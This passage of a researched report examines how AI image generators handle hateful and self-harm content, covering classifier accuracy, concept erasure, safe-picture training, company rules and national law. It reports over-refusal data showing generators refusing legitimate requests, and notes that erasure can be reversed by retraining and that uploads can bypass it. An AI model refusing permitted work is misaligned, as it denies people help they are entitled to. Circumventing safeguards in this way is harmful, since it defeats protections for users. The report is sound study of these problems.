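That figure is probably too pessimistic for a typical service. About a third of the study's pictures were violent, and a self-harm detector is more likely to wrongly flag violent pictures than ordinary ones. If the false-alarm rate on ordinary pictures were 1%, about 6% of the flags would be correct. This is still far too low for automatic blocking, but it might be acceptable for choosing which pictures a more careful system should examine.

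OpenAI's tool wrongly flagged one of the 1,406 pictures without self-harm. If self-harm pictures were equally rare here, about 17% of the tool's flags would be right, but a single false alarm is too little evidence for a precise estimate. The true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.4%, in which case about 4% of flags would be right. Lowering the threshold to catch more self-harm would also add false alarms.

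Small error rates matter more on a large service. OpenAI says ChatGPT and its tools for developers generate more than 3 billion pictures a week, The Next Web reports. A filter that wrongly blocked one harmless picture in 1,000 would block about 3 million of them each week. Even at one in 100,000, it would wrongly block about 30,000, too many for a small team of reviewers to examine carefully.

### Context, lettering and language

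A picture filter may need the user's prompt as well as the picture. Cheng and colleagues gave both to the AI judges they used to assess generated pictures, because a discriminatory picture may look harmless without its prompt. If a company sends only the finished picture to a separate moderation tool, the tool lacks that context.

Text inside a picture causes a different problem. Google says that harm that comes from combining a picture with the words on it is outside ShieldGemma 2's scope. That excludes most hateful memes. According to the October 2026 study, generated lettering is also often misspelled, distorted or tilted, which may prevent a filter from reading a slur that a person would recognise at once. A company could extract the words with text-recognition software and check them with OpenAI's text classifier. This would help with openly hateful captions, but not with an ordinary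 sentence that becomes hateful only beside a particular picture.

Filters can also perform unevenly across languages. In *Unsafe Synthetic Image Generation*, Pladet (2024) tested equivalent English and Dutch prompts for sexual pictures. Stable Diffusion 1.5 blocked 58% of the English prompts and only 11% of the Dutch ones. These rates overstate the difference in safety, because a model that understands little Dutch may draw something harmless that doesn't need blocking. Pladet found that lower block rates usually didn't lead to more unsafe pictures. DALL·E 3 blocked 95% of the English prompts and 94% of the Dutch ones, probably helped by translating prompts into English first.

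Pladet didn't test hate, so neither result may apply to it. Nudity looks much the same whatever language the user speaks, but a translation can lose the local meaning of a hateful joke. OpenAI says its moderation model is more accurate than its predecessor across 40 languages, but the model doesn't check pictures for hate in any language. The October 2026 study used only English prompts.

### When filters block legitimate requests

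People making recovery art or prevention posters are among the most likely to trigger a self-harm filter by mistake. A category that covers any depiction of self-harm may flag a drawing of healed scars even if the caption celebrates two years of recovery. Amazon's label for emaciated bodies has the same weakness. It could help find pictures that promote anorexia, but it could equally apply to a famine photograph or a medical textbook illustration.

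Classifiers can also flag anti-racist material because it shows hate symbols. Hive's *Visual Moderation*, the documentation for another commercial tool, describes a category that covers swastikas in graffiti and depictions of Hitler. A photograph of a Jewish grave vandalised with a swastika would fall under it, as would many pictures for a history lesson. Hive includes only Nazi-style swastikas, which it describes as clockwise, but Hindus often draw theirs clockwise too.

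Text classifiers can make a related mistake by treating the name of a group as a sign of hate, because hateful sentences often mention groups. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes an attempt to reduce this bias. Developers wrote insulting sentences with a gap for the subject, then filled the gap with a group to make a hateful example or with an object, such as a blanket, to make a harmless one. The added examples improved an earlier model's accuracy on hate, and OpenAI says they reduced the bias "to some degree". But the harmless examples insult objects, so they do little to teach a classifier that a poster defending immigrants is harmless.

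The best measurements of over-refusal come from Cheng and colleagues, who collected 4,600 prompts that sound dangerous but are meant to be harmless. They discarded prompts that were too obviously innocent, such as one for a cartoon character annihilating a fear of public speaking. They then tested 200 prompts per category, or 100 for DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT, along with harmful versions of the same prompts.

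| Service | Self-harm: harmless refused | Self-harm: harmful refused | Discrimination: harmless refused | Discrimination: harmful refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX1.1 Pro, strictest setting | 35.0% | 92.4% | 34.5% | 58.8% |
| Imagen 3 | 18.0% | 54.0% | 13.0% | 23.2% |
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 10.0% | 57.0% | 28.0% | 60.0% |
| DALL·E 3 for developers | 9.0% | 74.2% | 11.0% | 16.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 with an added filter | 4.0% | 6.1% | 0.0% | 1.0% |

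Across all the kinds of harm tested, services that responded more safely to harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The correlation was 0.898, where 1 means that the two rankings match perfectly. But a company can avoid some false refusals without making its service less safe. On self-harm, the developers' version of DALL·E 3 refused more harmful prompts than Imagen 3 and fewer harmless ones, which suggests that it was better at telling them apart.

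Telling harmful prompts from harmless ones was much harder. The same version of DALL·E 3 refused 16.0% of the harmful prompts and 11.0% of the harmless ones, a gap that chance could explain. A stricter threshold wouldn't help much if the filter can barely distinguish the two.

These services are now old. The percentages don't show how often ordinary users face a wrongful refusal, because the researchers chose prompts likely to cause one. Some of the refusals may have been reasonable, because between 3% and 19% of the supposedly harmless self-harm prompts, depending on the service, produced a picture that the AI judges rated harmful. The test has no separate results for recovery material or anti-racist art, so we don't know how often filters block either.

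Cheng and colleagues also tried rewriting harmless prompts to avoid false refusals. For prompts about illegal activities, this cut the refusal rate of DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT from 74% to 3%, but only 44% of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning. A charity that asks for a poster about suicide might therefore receive a vague picture about sadness that doesn't meet its needs.

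## Changing what the model itself will draw

Classifiers leave the generator unchanged. If a filter misses a request, or a user running the model on their own computer has removed the filter, the model draws whatever it has learned to draw. A developer can change what the model draws in four ways: by filtering the training pictures, by steering the model away from harmful content while it draws, by erasing a subject from its weights, or by training it to answer a harmful request with a safe picture. Researchers have tested these methods mostly on sexual content, and there is much less evidence on hate and self-harm.

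### Filtering the training data

OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) says that the company used its moderation tool and other classifiers to remove hateful and violent material from its training data. For image-generation data, it mentions filtering only explicit content, such as graphic sexual pictures and child sexual abuse material. OpenAI says it does most of its effective safety work after this stage, because filtering alone "cannot address nuanced and context-specific harms".

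Filtering one kind of harmful material out of a model's training data may not reduce other kinds in the pictures it produces. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) tested two versions of Stable Diffusion on 4,703 prompts written by real users. The developers had rigorously filtered sexual material out of the training data for version 2.0, but not for version 1.4. The table gives the share of pictures that automatic classifiers flagged as inappropriate.

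| Type of prompt | Version 1.4, unfiltered | Version 2.0, filtered for sexual material |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 35% | 29% |
| Hate | 40% | 44% |
| Self-harm | 40% | 40% |

The two versions also use different text encoders, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of filtering. Still, removing sexual pictures did not visibly improve results for hate or self-harm.

To remove hateful pictures from Stable Diffusion's main training set, a filter would have to check 2.32 billion captioned pictures. If one in 1,000 were hateful, and the filter caught 90% of those but wrongly removed 1% of the rest, it would delete about 2.1 million hateful pictures and 23 million harmless ones. About 232,000 hateful pictures would remain.

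Filters would remove more harmless pictures of some groups than of others. Schramowski and colleagues found that 90% of the 100 training pictures closest to the phrase "japanese body" showed explicit nudity, compared with an average of 22% for 50 countries. A nudity filter would therefore delete nearly all the pictures the model could learn from for that phrase. This would stop the model from sexualising Japanese women by default, but leave it few better pictures to learn from. A hate filter could do similar damage if it treated the name of a group as a sign of hate, as some text classifiers do. It would delete wedding photographs, news pictures and anti-racist posters along with the caricatures, but miss coded hate. Developers could add ordinary pictures of the group to compensate, but that takes far more work than deleting.

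Schramowski and colleagues also advise against removing all harmful material, because their method steers a model away from harmful content and works only if the model has learned what such content looks like.

### Steering the model as it draws

At each step, a diffusion model predicts the noise in a half-finished picture twice, once without any text and once with the prompt. The software then exaggerates the difference so that the picture follows the prompt closely. Safe Latent Diffusion adds a third prediction, based on a list of unwanted subjects, and pushes the picture away from it:

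guided noise = ε(z) + g × [ε(z, p) − ε(z) − γ]

γ = μ × [ε(z, s) − ε(z)]

μ = the smaller of 1 and |k × (ε(z, p) − ε(z, s))| if ε(z, p) − ε(z, s) < λ, and 0 otherwise

- z is the half-finished picture, in compressed form.
- p is the user's prompt, and s is the list of unwanted subjects.
- ε(z), ε(z, p) and ε(z, s) are the noise predictions with no text, with the prompt and with the list.
- g is the guidance scale, which sets how much the software exaggerates the difference.
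- γ is the safety term, and μ is its strength at each spot in the picture.
- k is the safety scale, and λ is the threshold that decides where the safety term applies.

The paper prints μ with "max" where this version has "the smaller of", but its explanation describes a strength capped at 1.

In an invented example, the predictions for one spot in the picture are 0.1 without text, 0.3 with the prompt and 0.4 with the list, while g is 5, k is 1,000 and λ is 0.01. Without the safety term, the guided noise is 0.1 + 5 × (0.3 − 0.1), or 1.1. The prompt's prediction minus the list's is −0.1, which is below the threshold, so the safety term applies. Multiplying this difference by k gives a size of 100, which the cap reduces to 1, so γ is 1 × (0.4 − 0.1), or 0.3. The guided noise becomes 0.1 + 5 × (0.2 − 0.3), or −0.4, so the software pushes this spot in the opposite direction.

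At another spot, the list's prediction might be −0.2. The difference is then 0.5, which is above the threshold, so μ is 0 and the guided noise stays at 1.1. This lets the method change part of a picture and leave the rest as it was.

The full method usually waits for several steps before it intervenes, which lets the overall composition settle. It also carries over part of the safety term from earlier steps, so a large unwanted area changes faster. The list has 20 entries, including hate, humiliation, suicide, blood and weapons. These are the results for Stable Diffusion 1.4:

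| Setting | Hate prompts: pictures flagged | Self-harm prompts: pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 40% | 40% |
| Medium | 20% | 16% |
| Strong | 15% | 10% |
| Maximum | 9% | 7% |

Schramowski and colleagues say the classifier wrongly flags harmless pictures at about the rates in the bottom row, so the maximum setting may have removed nearly everything the classifier could detect.

It is much less certain that the method removed hate. The researchers collected the hate prompts by searching a gallery of generated pictures for the word "hate", which could return angry faces and frightening monsters as well as attacks on a protected group. The main classifier learned from photographs that Americans had rated as moral or immoral, so it had no particular training in antisemitic codes or caricatures of Muslims. The drop from 40% to 9% therefore shows that the pictures became less unpleasant,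 and only indirectly that they became less hateful. The figures are also dated, because the model is four years old.

### Erasing a subject

Concept erasure changes the weights themselves, so the software has nothing extra to run when someone makes a picture. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Safe Self-Distillation of Internet-Scale Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, retrained Stable Diffusion with a simple target:

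loss = ‖ε(z, s) − ε(z)‖²

Training reduces the squared difference between the model's prediction for s, the subject to erase, and its prediction without any text. At the first invented spot above, those predictions are 0.4 and 0.1, so the loss is 0.3², or 0.09. Training keeps the 0.1 fixed and moves the 0.4 towards it. Once the two match, the subject's name adds nothing to the picture, because the guidance scale multiplies a difference of zero.

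Retraining can also make a model forget things it should keep. To limit this, Kim and colleagues kept a second copy of the model that moved only slightly towards the retrained version after each update, and used this slower copy as the finished model. When they erased Van Gogh's style, the retrained version began producing realistic photographs when asked for his sunflowers, while the slower copy still produced paintings of sunflowers, but in a different style.

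Kim and colleagues erased all 20 concepts on the Safe Latent Diffusion list from the model at once, and the share of pictures flagged as harmful fell from 24.42% to 5.03%. They didn't report results for hate or self-harm separately. The edited model's pictures also matched ordinary captions less well than those from any other method they compared, so the added safety came with some loss of ability to follow instructions.

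Zheng and colleagues report the two harms separately in a test from November 2026. Their method addresses a weakness in earlier approaches, which often trained on half-finished pictures from the original model. An edited model produces different half-finished pictures, which it has not been trained on, and small errors can build up from step to step. Zheng and colleagues let the edited model draw by itself, starting from noise. Training reduces the squared difference between its move at each step and the move the original model would make from the same point if the prompt were safe. For ordinary prompts, the edited model learns to copy the original exactly.

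On Stable Diffusion 1.4, this cut the share of flagged pictures from 21.2% to 4.7% for hate prompts and from 35.5% to 3.8% for self-harm prompts. The researchers also tested Z-Image, a newer open-weight model. The last column gives its score on GenEval, a standard test of whether a picture contains what the prompt describes.

| Version of Z-Image | Hate | Self-harm | GenEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
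| Unedited | 19.0% | 13.5% | 61.2 |
| Edited with the new method | 4.8% | 5.2% | 55.2 |
| Edited with an adapted older method | 1.7% | 1.2% | 14.5 |

The older method produced fewer harmful pictures largely because it ruined the model's ability to draw what people asked for, as the last column shows.

These results are encouraging, but Zheng and colleagues used the same collection of prompts and main classifier as Schramowski and colleagues, so their hate figures have the same weakness. The two studies' results also can't be compared directly, because 40% of unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures on hate prompts were flagged in one and 21.2% in the other.

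*Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) reports that an erased model may pass a test with one starting noise and still draw unsafe pictures from others with the same prompt. If, for example, 5% of starting noises still lead to a harmful picture, a test that makes one picture from a prompt would miss the problem 95% of the time, and a test that makes 20 would miss it about 36% of the time.

### Why hate and self-harm are hard to erase

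It is harder to decide what to erase from a model for hate and self-harm than for a cartoon character, because hate and self-harm have no single look and their visual elements are legitimate in many other pictures.

| Element | Pictures that should remain | What can make it harmful |
|---|---|---|
| A blade | Cooking, surgery, woodwork | A scene that presents self-injury as a relief |
| A scar | Recovery stories, medical teaching, portraits | A caption that recommends self-harm |
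| A religious garment | Weddings, worship, daily life | A scene that shows the wearer as vermin |
| A swastika | Hindu temples, history lessons | A scene that celebrates Nazism |

*AlignGuard* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example, in which a knife is harmless in a kitchen but not in a scene of harassment. To prevent the harmful picture, a developer has to erase the combination but keep both of its parts. The combinations also multiply quickly. Fifty groups and 40 degrading comparisons make 2,000 pairs, while Liu and colleagues say that earlier methods damaged the model once the list of subjects to erase passed about 100. *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (2025), a survey of the field, describes COGFD, which uses a language model to work out which combinations to erase. This fits the problem better, but the language model may pass on its biases about which combinations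 are harmful.

*TRCE* (2025) points out that prompts for harmful pictures often don't name the harm. If a developer erases the word "suicide" from a model, a prompt that describes a peaceful death without using the word may still produce a harmful picture. An edit broad enough to block such prompts will probably also damage the model's pictures of innocent subjects.

Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, prove that this trade-off has a lower limit, under assumptions about how smoothly a model's pictures change with its internal activity:

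damage to other subjects ≥ κ × (1 − ε) / L

Here κ is the share of the erased subject's internal representation that overlaps with other subjects. ε is the highest chance that any prompt still produces the erased subject, and L measures how strongly the pictures respond to internal changes. The researchers estimated an overlap of 0.27 for castles and 0.89 for dogs. If ε and L are the same for both, erasing dogs must do at least 3.3 times as much damage.

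In tests of 13 methods for erasing a subject from a model, none blocked more than 90% of direct requests for the subject while keeping more than 80% of the model's ability to draw related ones. The most aggressive method blocked 99.8% of requests and kept 18% of that ability. With less aggressive methods, the model often still drew the subject when the prompt described its usual surroundings. For example, a prompt about a jockey at a racetrack still produced a horse. Some of the damage to related subjects was unavoidable, since labradors were counted as related to dogs and a model that can't draw dogs can't draw labradors. But erasing horses also made the model worse at drawing donkeys, which aren't a kind of horse.

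In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) found similar damage with five methods and concluded that the edited models weren't ready for deployment. In their tests of closely related subjects, such as different kinds of fish, the most thorough method cut successful drawings of the erased subject from 83.3% to 4.2%, but it also cut successful drawings of the related subjects from 92.1% to 36.7%.

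Wang and colleagues tested only objects, so the size of the trade-off for hate and self-harm is unknown. It could well be severe, because a Nazi swastika and a Hindu one are nearly the same shape, and a hateful picture of a man in a skullcap has much in common with an ordinary portrait of him. Developers could estimate this overlap before editing a model, and use a picture filter instead where it is high.

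### Training the model to answer with a safe picture

The fourth method teaches the model what to draw instead of a harmful image. Liu and colleagues had a language model list 723 harmful concepts in seven categories, including hate, and write prompts that contained them. It then rewrote each prompt to remove the harmful concept while changing as little else as possible. The image generator drew both versions, producing matching pairs of unsafe and safe pictures without human labelling.

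They then trained the generator to prefer the safe picture even when it received the unsafe prompt. The training compares the new model with the original on how well each removes noise from the two pictures:

loss = −log σ(β × margin)

The margin is the fall in the new model's error on the safe picture plus the rise in its error on the unsafe one. σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the margin counts. If the error on the safe picture falls from 0.20 to 0.18 and the error on the unsafe one rises from 0.20 to 0.25, the margin is 0.07. With β set to 10, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.40. A second part of the training rewards the same safe picture for the safe prompt, so the model doesn't learn to ignore prompts in general.

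The quality of the pairs matters a great deal for hateful images. If the unsafe picture shows a Muslim man as a snake and the safe one shows a man with no sign of any religion, the model could learn to avoid drawing the snake, the Muslim man or both. A better pair would keep the man's religious clothing and remove only the degrading comparison. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk in erasure, where a badly chosen safe target can teach the model a biased replacement.

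*DETONATE* (Prasad, Borah and colleagues, 2025) presents about 100,000 pairs built from real hateful posts, with labels checked by people. Such posts are closer to the hate people encounter online than prompts invented by a language model. But the collection covers only race, gender and disability, with no category for religion. The researchers also left out pictures that are hateful only in light of their prompt, so a model trained on the pairs learns little about coded hate.

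A safe picture may be the wrong response to a request involving self-harm. If a distressed user asks for a picture in which death brings peace and receives a sunny landscape, the generator has avoided producing a harmful picture but hasn't offered help. The user may not know that the request was changed. A chat assistant such as ChatGPT, whose "thinking" mode also turns harmful requests into safe pictures, could explain the change and suggest support.

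### What lasts after release

Further training can undo these changes in an open-weight model. *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that it reversed leading erasure methods, and proposes a method that is harder to reverse. One likely reason is that erasure often leaves much of the model unchanged. Kim and colleagues, for instance, retrained only the layers that connect the text to the picture. Other research, including *GIFT* (2025), tries to make models resist harmful retraining without losing their safe abilities.

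How a developer releases the change also affects how easily users can undo it. Liu and colleagues first store their change as a small add-on, which a user could leave out, and note that merging it into the main weights makes it harder to reverse. Neither approach helps if the unedited model is already public. If even one person retrains a model and shares the result, many others can use it without any technical skill.

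Retraining a model for one purpose doesn't necessarily restore every forbidden subject, though. The two models that hobbyists retrained for sexual pictures were no worse than standard ones on hate or self-harm. But this is weak evidence about erasure, because nobody had erased those subjects from the original models.

Most people who download a generator, or use an app built on one, probably never retrain it, so a change to the weights still protects them. It can also prevent harmful pictures that nobody requested. In tests by Schramowski and colleagues, an automatic text checker rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic, yet classifiers flagged 39% of the pictures that Stable Diffusion made from them. Even if a quarter of those flags were false alarms, a filter for toxic prompts would have missed most of the harmful pictures.

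Protection is weaker when the user starts from an existing picture. Zheng and colleagues tested only written prompts, and they warn that an erased subject might come back through an uploaded picture or an editing tool. Someone who edits a photograph of a real person into a hateful scene is using that route. On a hosted generator, the company's outer checks still cover uploads and edits, and erasure and safe-picture training last as long as the company keeps them.

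## What companies forbid and what the law requires

Filters and retrained models enforce rules that somebody has already chosen. Somebody has to decide, for example, whether a history teacher should be able to generate a picture with a swastika in it, however accurately a filter can detect swastikas. For most generators the company decides, because most of the relevant law covers sharing pictures rather than making them.

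### Three positions on permission

Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* describe the service as open by default and require every picture, including private and deleted ones, to be "Safe For Work", so that the site stays welcoming to as many people as possible. ADL also favors refusal when it comes to hate, and says that refusing would "ideally have been the norm" for the prompts it sent to video generators. It argues that basic testing should have caught many of them because they used old and obvious antisemitic stereotypes. For more obscure codes, it wants companies to hire people who follow extremist language and to work with outside groups.

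OpenAI judges pictures by context and likely harm. In March 2025 it loosened its rules when it released a new image generator in ChatGPT. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025), Joanne Jang, who led the company's work on model behaviour, described the change as a move from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" towards preventing real-world harm. Jang argues that a company notices when its generator draws something offensive, but not when a refusal prevents a useful picture. Refusals can also insult people. Without clear guidelines, the model had refused to make someone in a picture look more Asian or heavier, which implied that something was wrong with being either.

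Jang said that banning swastikas completely could erase meaningful conversations, because the symbol also appears in educational and cultural settings. The rule OpenAI published with the generator permits hateful symbols "in a critical, educational, or otherwise neutral context" if the picture doesn't clearly praise or endorse an extremist agenda. OpenAI still tries to block extremist propaganda and pictures that promote or facilitate self-harm, and adds protections against both for users it believes may be under 18. OpenAI may also have had commercial and political motives for this policy. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* points out that the rival generator in Grok 3 had almost no restrictions and that hateful material was becoming more acceptable in American public life.

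SpaceXSI (formerly xAI), the maker of Grok, gives users much more freedom in what they create. Its acceptable use policy (SpaceXSI, 2026) aims to "maximize your control" and lets people use the service freely if they obey the law, act safely and don't harm others. Under its *Terms of Service* (SpaceXSI, 2026), users are responsible for what Grok produces and must check it before they share it. The social network X, where many people use Grok, has its own rules on distribution. According to CyberWell, X often limits the reach of a rule-breaking post instead of deleting it. Since March 2026, X has also suspended users from its revenue-sharing programme for 90 days if they post generated pictures of a war without saying that AI made them.

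The best argument for acting on distribution is that a hateful picture doesn't degrade anyone in public until someone posts it. The post also gives a moderator more context for judging the picture.

OpenAI and its critics disagree less than they seem to. ADL's prompts were for propaganda, not classroom illustrations. CyberWell wants AI companies to define hate and name the groups they protect, and it wants platforms to stop accepting a "satire" or "educational" tag as an excuse. A company could do all of this and still let a teacher generate a swastika for a lesson. They mainly disagree about what to do when the software can't tell whether a use is harmful. Jang wrote that OpenAI was still improving its methods for identifying harmful uses of hate symbols, and classifiers remain weak on coded hate, so a permissive rule will allow some images it was meant to exclude.

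OpenAI's tests give some indication of the downsides of stricter refusals. The company tested its image generator first with only its prompt and image filters, then with chatbot refusals added. The results cover violent, abusive and hateful images, the category in which OpenAI also put its self-harm rules.

| Test conversations | Result | Filters only | Filters and chatbot refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
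| From human testers | Unsafe picture | 8.6% | 4.8% |
| From human testers | Legitimate request refused | 8.3% | 20.5% |
| Written by software | Unsafe picture | 4.1% | 3.2% |
| Written by software | Legitimate request refused | 11.1% | 17.9% |

OpenAI doesn't specify whether both rates are shares of the same conversations. If they are, the chatbot wrongly refused about three extra requests for every unsafe picture it prevented in the human test, and seven or eight in the other test. But these conversations were unusually difficult. On prompts meant to resemble real use, across all kinds of harm, wrongful refusals rose only from 0.4% to 0.7%, while unsafe pictures fell from 7.1% to 6.8%. Most users would hardly notice the stricter system, but it wrongly refuses more requests from people with legitimate reasons to ask for disturbing pictures.

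### A teacher, a teenager and a propagandist

| Request | Refuse broadly | Judge by context | Act on distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A history teacher wants a picture of a Nazi rally for a lesson | Probably refuses | Allows it | Allows it |
| A distressed teenager wants a picture in which death brings peace | Refuses | Refuses, if the software sees that the picture promotes suicide | Draws it, and can act only if the teenager posts it |
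| A propagandist wants a minority drawn as vermin | Refuses | Refuses, if the software understands the message | Draws it, and relies on platforms to remove it |

Refusing the teacher's request does fairly little harm, because archives hold real photographs of Nazi rallies, which are better historical evidence anyway. A refusal does more harm if the lesson needs something that no archive has, such as an invented poster for pupils to analyse. A generator can't check that someone is a teacher, but OpenAI's rule mostly avoids this problem because it applies to the picture, whoever asks for it. The rule can allow an image of a rally that resembles a news photograph, but should block a heroic recruitment poster.

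Restricting how images are shared does little to protect an at-risk teenager, who may be the only person to see the picture. Refusing to generate the image is better, but a very broad rule would also stop the same teenager from making a picture about getting better. Adobe forbids content that encourages self-harm but makes a sensible exception for people who responsibly discuss their own past experience of it, for example in a project about how art helped them overcome suicidal thoughts.

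A hosted generator can refuse a request, but a propagandist with an open-weight model can ignore every rule about what images people may create. Only the platforms where the image appears can then do much, so even people who favour broad refusals need good moderation there. But if only platforms act, many people may see a video before they remove it. CyberWell suggests that platforms limit the spread of suspect posts while they decide whether to remove them.

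The case for blocking an image before it is generated is therefore stronger for self-harm than for hate, at least when the user may be under 18. OpenAI's approach to hateful images seems reasonable in principle, but it needs software that recognises hateful caricatures as reliably as hateful symbols.

### What the companies' rules say

| Company | Suicide and self-harm | Hate | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
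| OpenAI | Bans promotion and facilitation, including of disordered eating | Bans hate-based violence | Individual partners may get approval; the 2025 rules allow hate symbols in neutral or educational settings |
| Google | Bans content that facilitates self-harm | Bans content that facilitates hatred or hate speech | Education, documentary, science, art or a substantial public benefit |
| SpaceXSI | Bans promoting critical harm to human life, including the user's own | No named category, but bans content that is illegal where the user is | None for hate or self-harm |
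| Midjourney | No named category, but bans gore and discourages disturbing pictures | Bans pictures that people may see as racist or derogatory to a community | None listed |
| Civitai | Bans depictions of self-harm | Not part of the ban described below | None described |

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November, forbid promoting suicide, which covers images that glorify it, but they are a poor fit for hateful images. A caricature of a greedy Jewish banker, for example, contains no violence, so it would have to count as harassment or fall under some other heading. According to ADL, the policy in force before 29 October 2025 did cover promoting hate. OpenAI still tests its image generator for hate as a separate category and blocks such images, so it evidently enforces more than its public policy describes, which makes it hard for users to know what is allowed.

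Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) names hate speech without defining it, and its word "facilitates" fits self-harm instructions better than a beautiful picture of a death. Google added exceptions in December 2024 and said in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that the update changed neither the substance of the rules nor their enforcement. CyberWell worries that such exceptions lead to inconsistent decisions. That criticism is fair for a list this short, though a rule without exceptions would treat documentary-makers and propagandists the same way.

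SpaceXSI doesn't explain what it means by "critically" harming human life. The phrase plainly covers suicide, but it may leave out less dangerous self-injury and thinspiration. The company's rule on hate depends largely on local law, so the same caricature could be acceptable in Texas and forbidden in Germany.

Midjourney has the broadest rule on hate in the table. It also counts blood and pictures of a shooting or bombing as gore, which could rule out many images for history lessons. Even so, its request that users avoid disturbing pictures is poorly suited to images that glorify suicide.

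Civitai is a website where people share open-weight models and the images they make with them. It banned self-harm content after pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. It also banned incest content and certain fetishes in the same announcement. Payment processors can thus change a host's rules without a new law, though they are not accountable to voters and do not have to explain how they decide what to prohibit.

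Neither a host nor a developer can enforce its rules on models that people have already downloaded. Stability AI's *Acceptable Use Policy* forbids using its technology to encourage self-harm or to promote hateful content based on protected attributes. This policy is clearer than several of the rules in the table, but compliance is voluntary when people run the models on their own computers.

### From written rules to practice

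A strict rule has little effect if the software doesn't enforce it. Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) reported that in January 2026 Grok made sexualised images of children and published them on X, although its own policy forbade this. Enforcement can also vary between products under one company's rules, as ADL's test of OpenAI's Sora 1 and Sora 2 showed.

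Google's help page *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes automated and human review, followed by a notice to the user and, for repeated violations, limits on the account. Its examples of misuse include scams, hacking and child abuse but not hate or self-harm. Google may still check for both, but users can't tell from the page how thoroughly. Companies seldom publish such details. CyberWell found that their transparency reports, if they exist, mostly cover government requests and legal compliance.

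Outsiders can break a company's rules by testing its safeguards. OpenAI forbids "unsolicited safety testing", and SpaceXSI forbids adversarial prompting without its written consent. The companies have a reasonable motive, since a tester's requests look much like an abuser's. But a campaign group that repeated ADL's test today could lose its accounts, and a company could approve only friendly testers. Laws that require independent audits and give researchers access, as CyberWell recommends, would be a better solution.

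**Age checks.** Rules for minors work only if the company knows who is a minor. OpenAI bans exposing under-18s to graphic self-harm and promoting unhealthy dieting to them. It applies extra protections to users it believes may be under 18, so it may restrict some adults and miss some teenagers. SpaceXSI requires users to be at least 13, and those under 18 to have a parent's permission. Its terms ask users to confirm that they are old enough, but a younger child can lie. Protections can fail even when an account is registered as a teenager's. Ekō used such accounts to make harmful videos on Sora 2.

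**Crisis support.** ChatGPT shows local crisis services, encourages people to contact a professional or someone they trust, and directs them to emergency help in the most serious cases, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*. Common Sense Media (2026) found that Grok pointed users to help only after the most explicit mentions of self-harm. Both accounts describe chatbot conversations, but an image generator without a chat window may be able to offer support only in its refusal message.

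**Complaints.** In September 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate used an account posing as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin to report 20 harmful ChatGPT answers through OpenAI's form for European users. OpenAI replied to one report within two weeks, without identifying which report it was answering. The answers were text, and a test with one account is too small to give a reliable response rate. The result is still poor, given that the form has a category for suicide and self-harm. People whose accounts have been restricted can appeal to OpenAI, Google or SpaceXSI, but that doesn't help someone who has seen a harmful picture.

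### Who has a duty under the law

The table simplifies four legal systems.

| Place | User | Generator | Host of models or pictures | Social platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Can commit a crime by encouraging suicide or stirring up hatred | Has duties if users share pictures on it or it searches the web | Has duties if users share content | Must remove illegal content and protect children |
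| European Union | Depends on national criminal law | Must mark its pictures as artificial | Must act on reports of illegal content | Same, plus a complaints system; the largest must also reduce wider risks |
| Australia | Can commit a crime by displaying Nazi symbols publicly | May have to protect children and block extreme material | Has duties over extreme material | Must protect children and block extreme material |
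| United States | Free to make and share most such pictures | Few duties, mostly under state law | Largely protected from liability for users' content | Same |

**United Kingdom.** In England and Wales it is a crime to intentionally encourage suicide or serious self-harm, and a picture could count as encouragement. Someone who posts a picture that romanticises a death, but doesn't intend to encourage suicide or self-harm, would probably not be guilty.

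The Public Order Act 1986 treats racial and religious hatred differently. Abusive or insulting material may be enough for the offence of stirring up racial hatred, which covers Jews and Sikhs because courts have recognised them as ethnic groups. The offence of stirring up religious hatred requires threatening material and an intent to stir up hatred, and the Act protects ridicule and insults aimed at religions. A picture of Jewish people as rats could therefore be easier to prosecute than the same picture of Muslims.

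The Online Safety Act 2023 requires services where users see each other's content to deal with illegal material. Services that children are likely to use must also prevent children from seeing content that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, and protect them from content that incites hatred. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The Act doesn't require platforms to remove hateful but legal pictures from adults' feeds.

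Ofcom explained in November 2024 that the UK's Online Safety Act treats AI-generated content like any other content once users share it. A generator with a public gallery can therefore be a regulated service itself. As passed, the Act mostly didn't cover generators that don't search the web and that show each picture only to the person who requested it. The government announced in February 2026 that it would extend the duties on illegal content to all AI chatbots, but those duties alone wouldn't cover a picture that glorifies suicide and is legal.

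Civitai blocked British users in July 2025 because of the Act. In a notice quoted in the forum post *Civitai, a popular platform for hosting AI-generated images and a model repository*, it said compliance wasn't feasible because of biometric age checks, complicated risk assessments and personal liability for staff. Ofcom also accepts checks that aren't biometric, such as those using a credit card, so Civitai somewhat overstated the burden. The case shows that the law can affect a foreign site that hosts open models. British users lost easy access to the whole site, including its harmless models, but nobody had to delete a model they already had.

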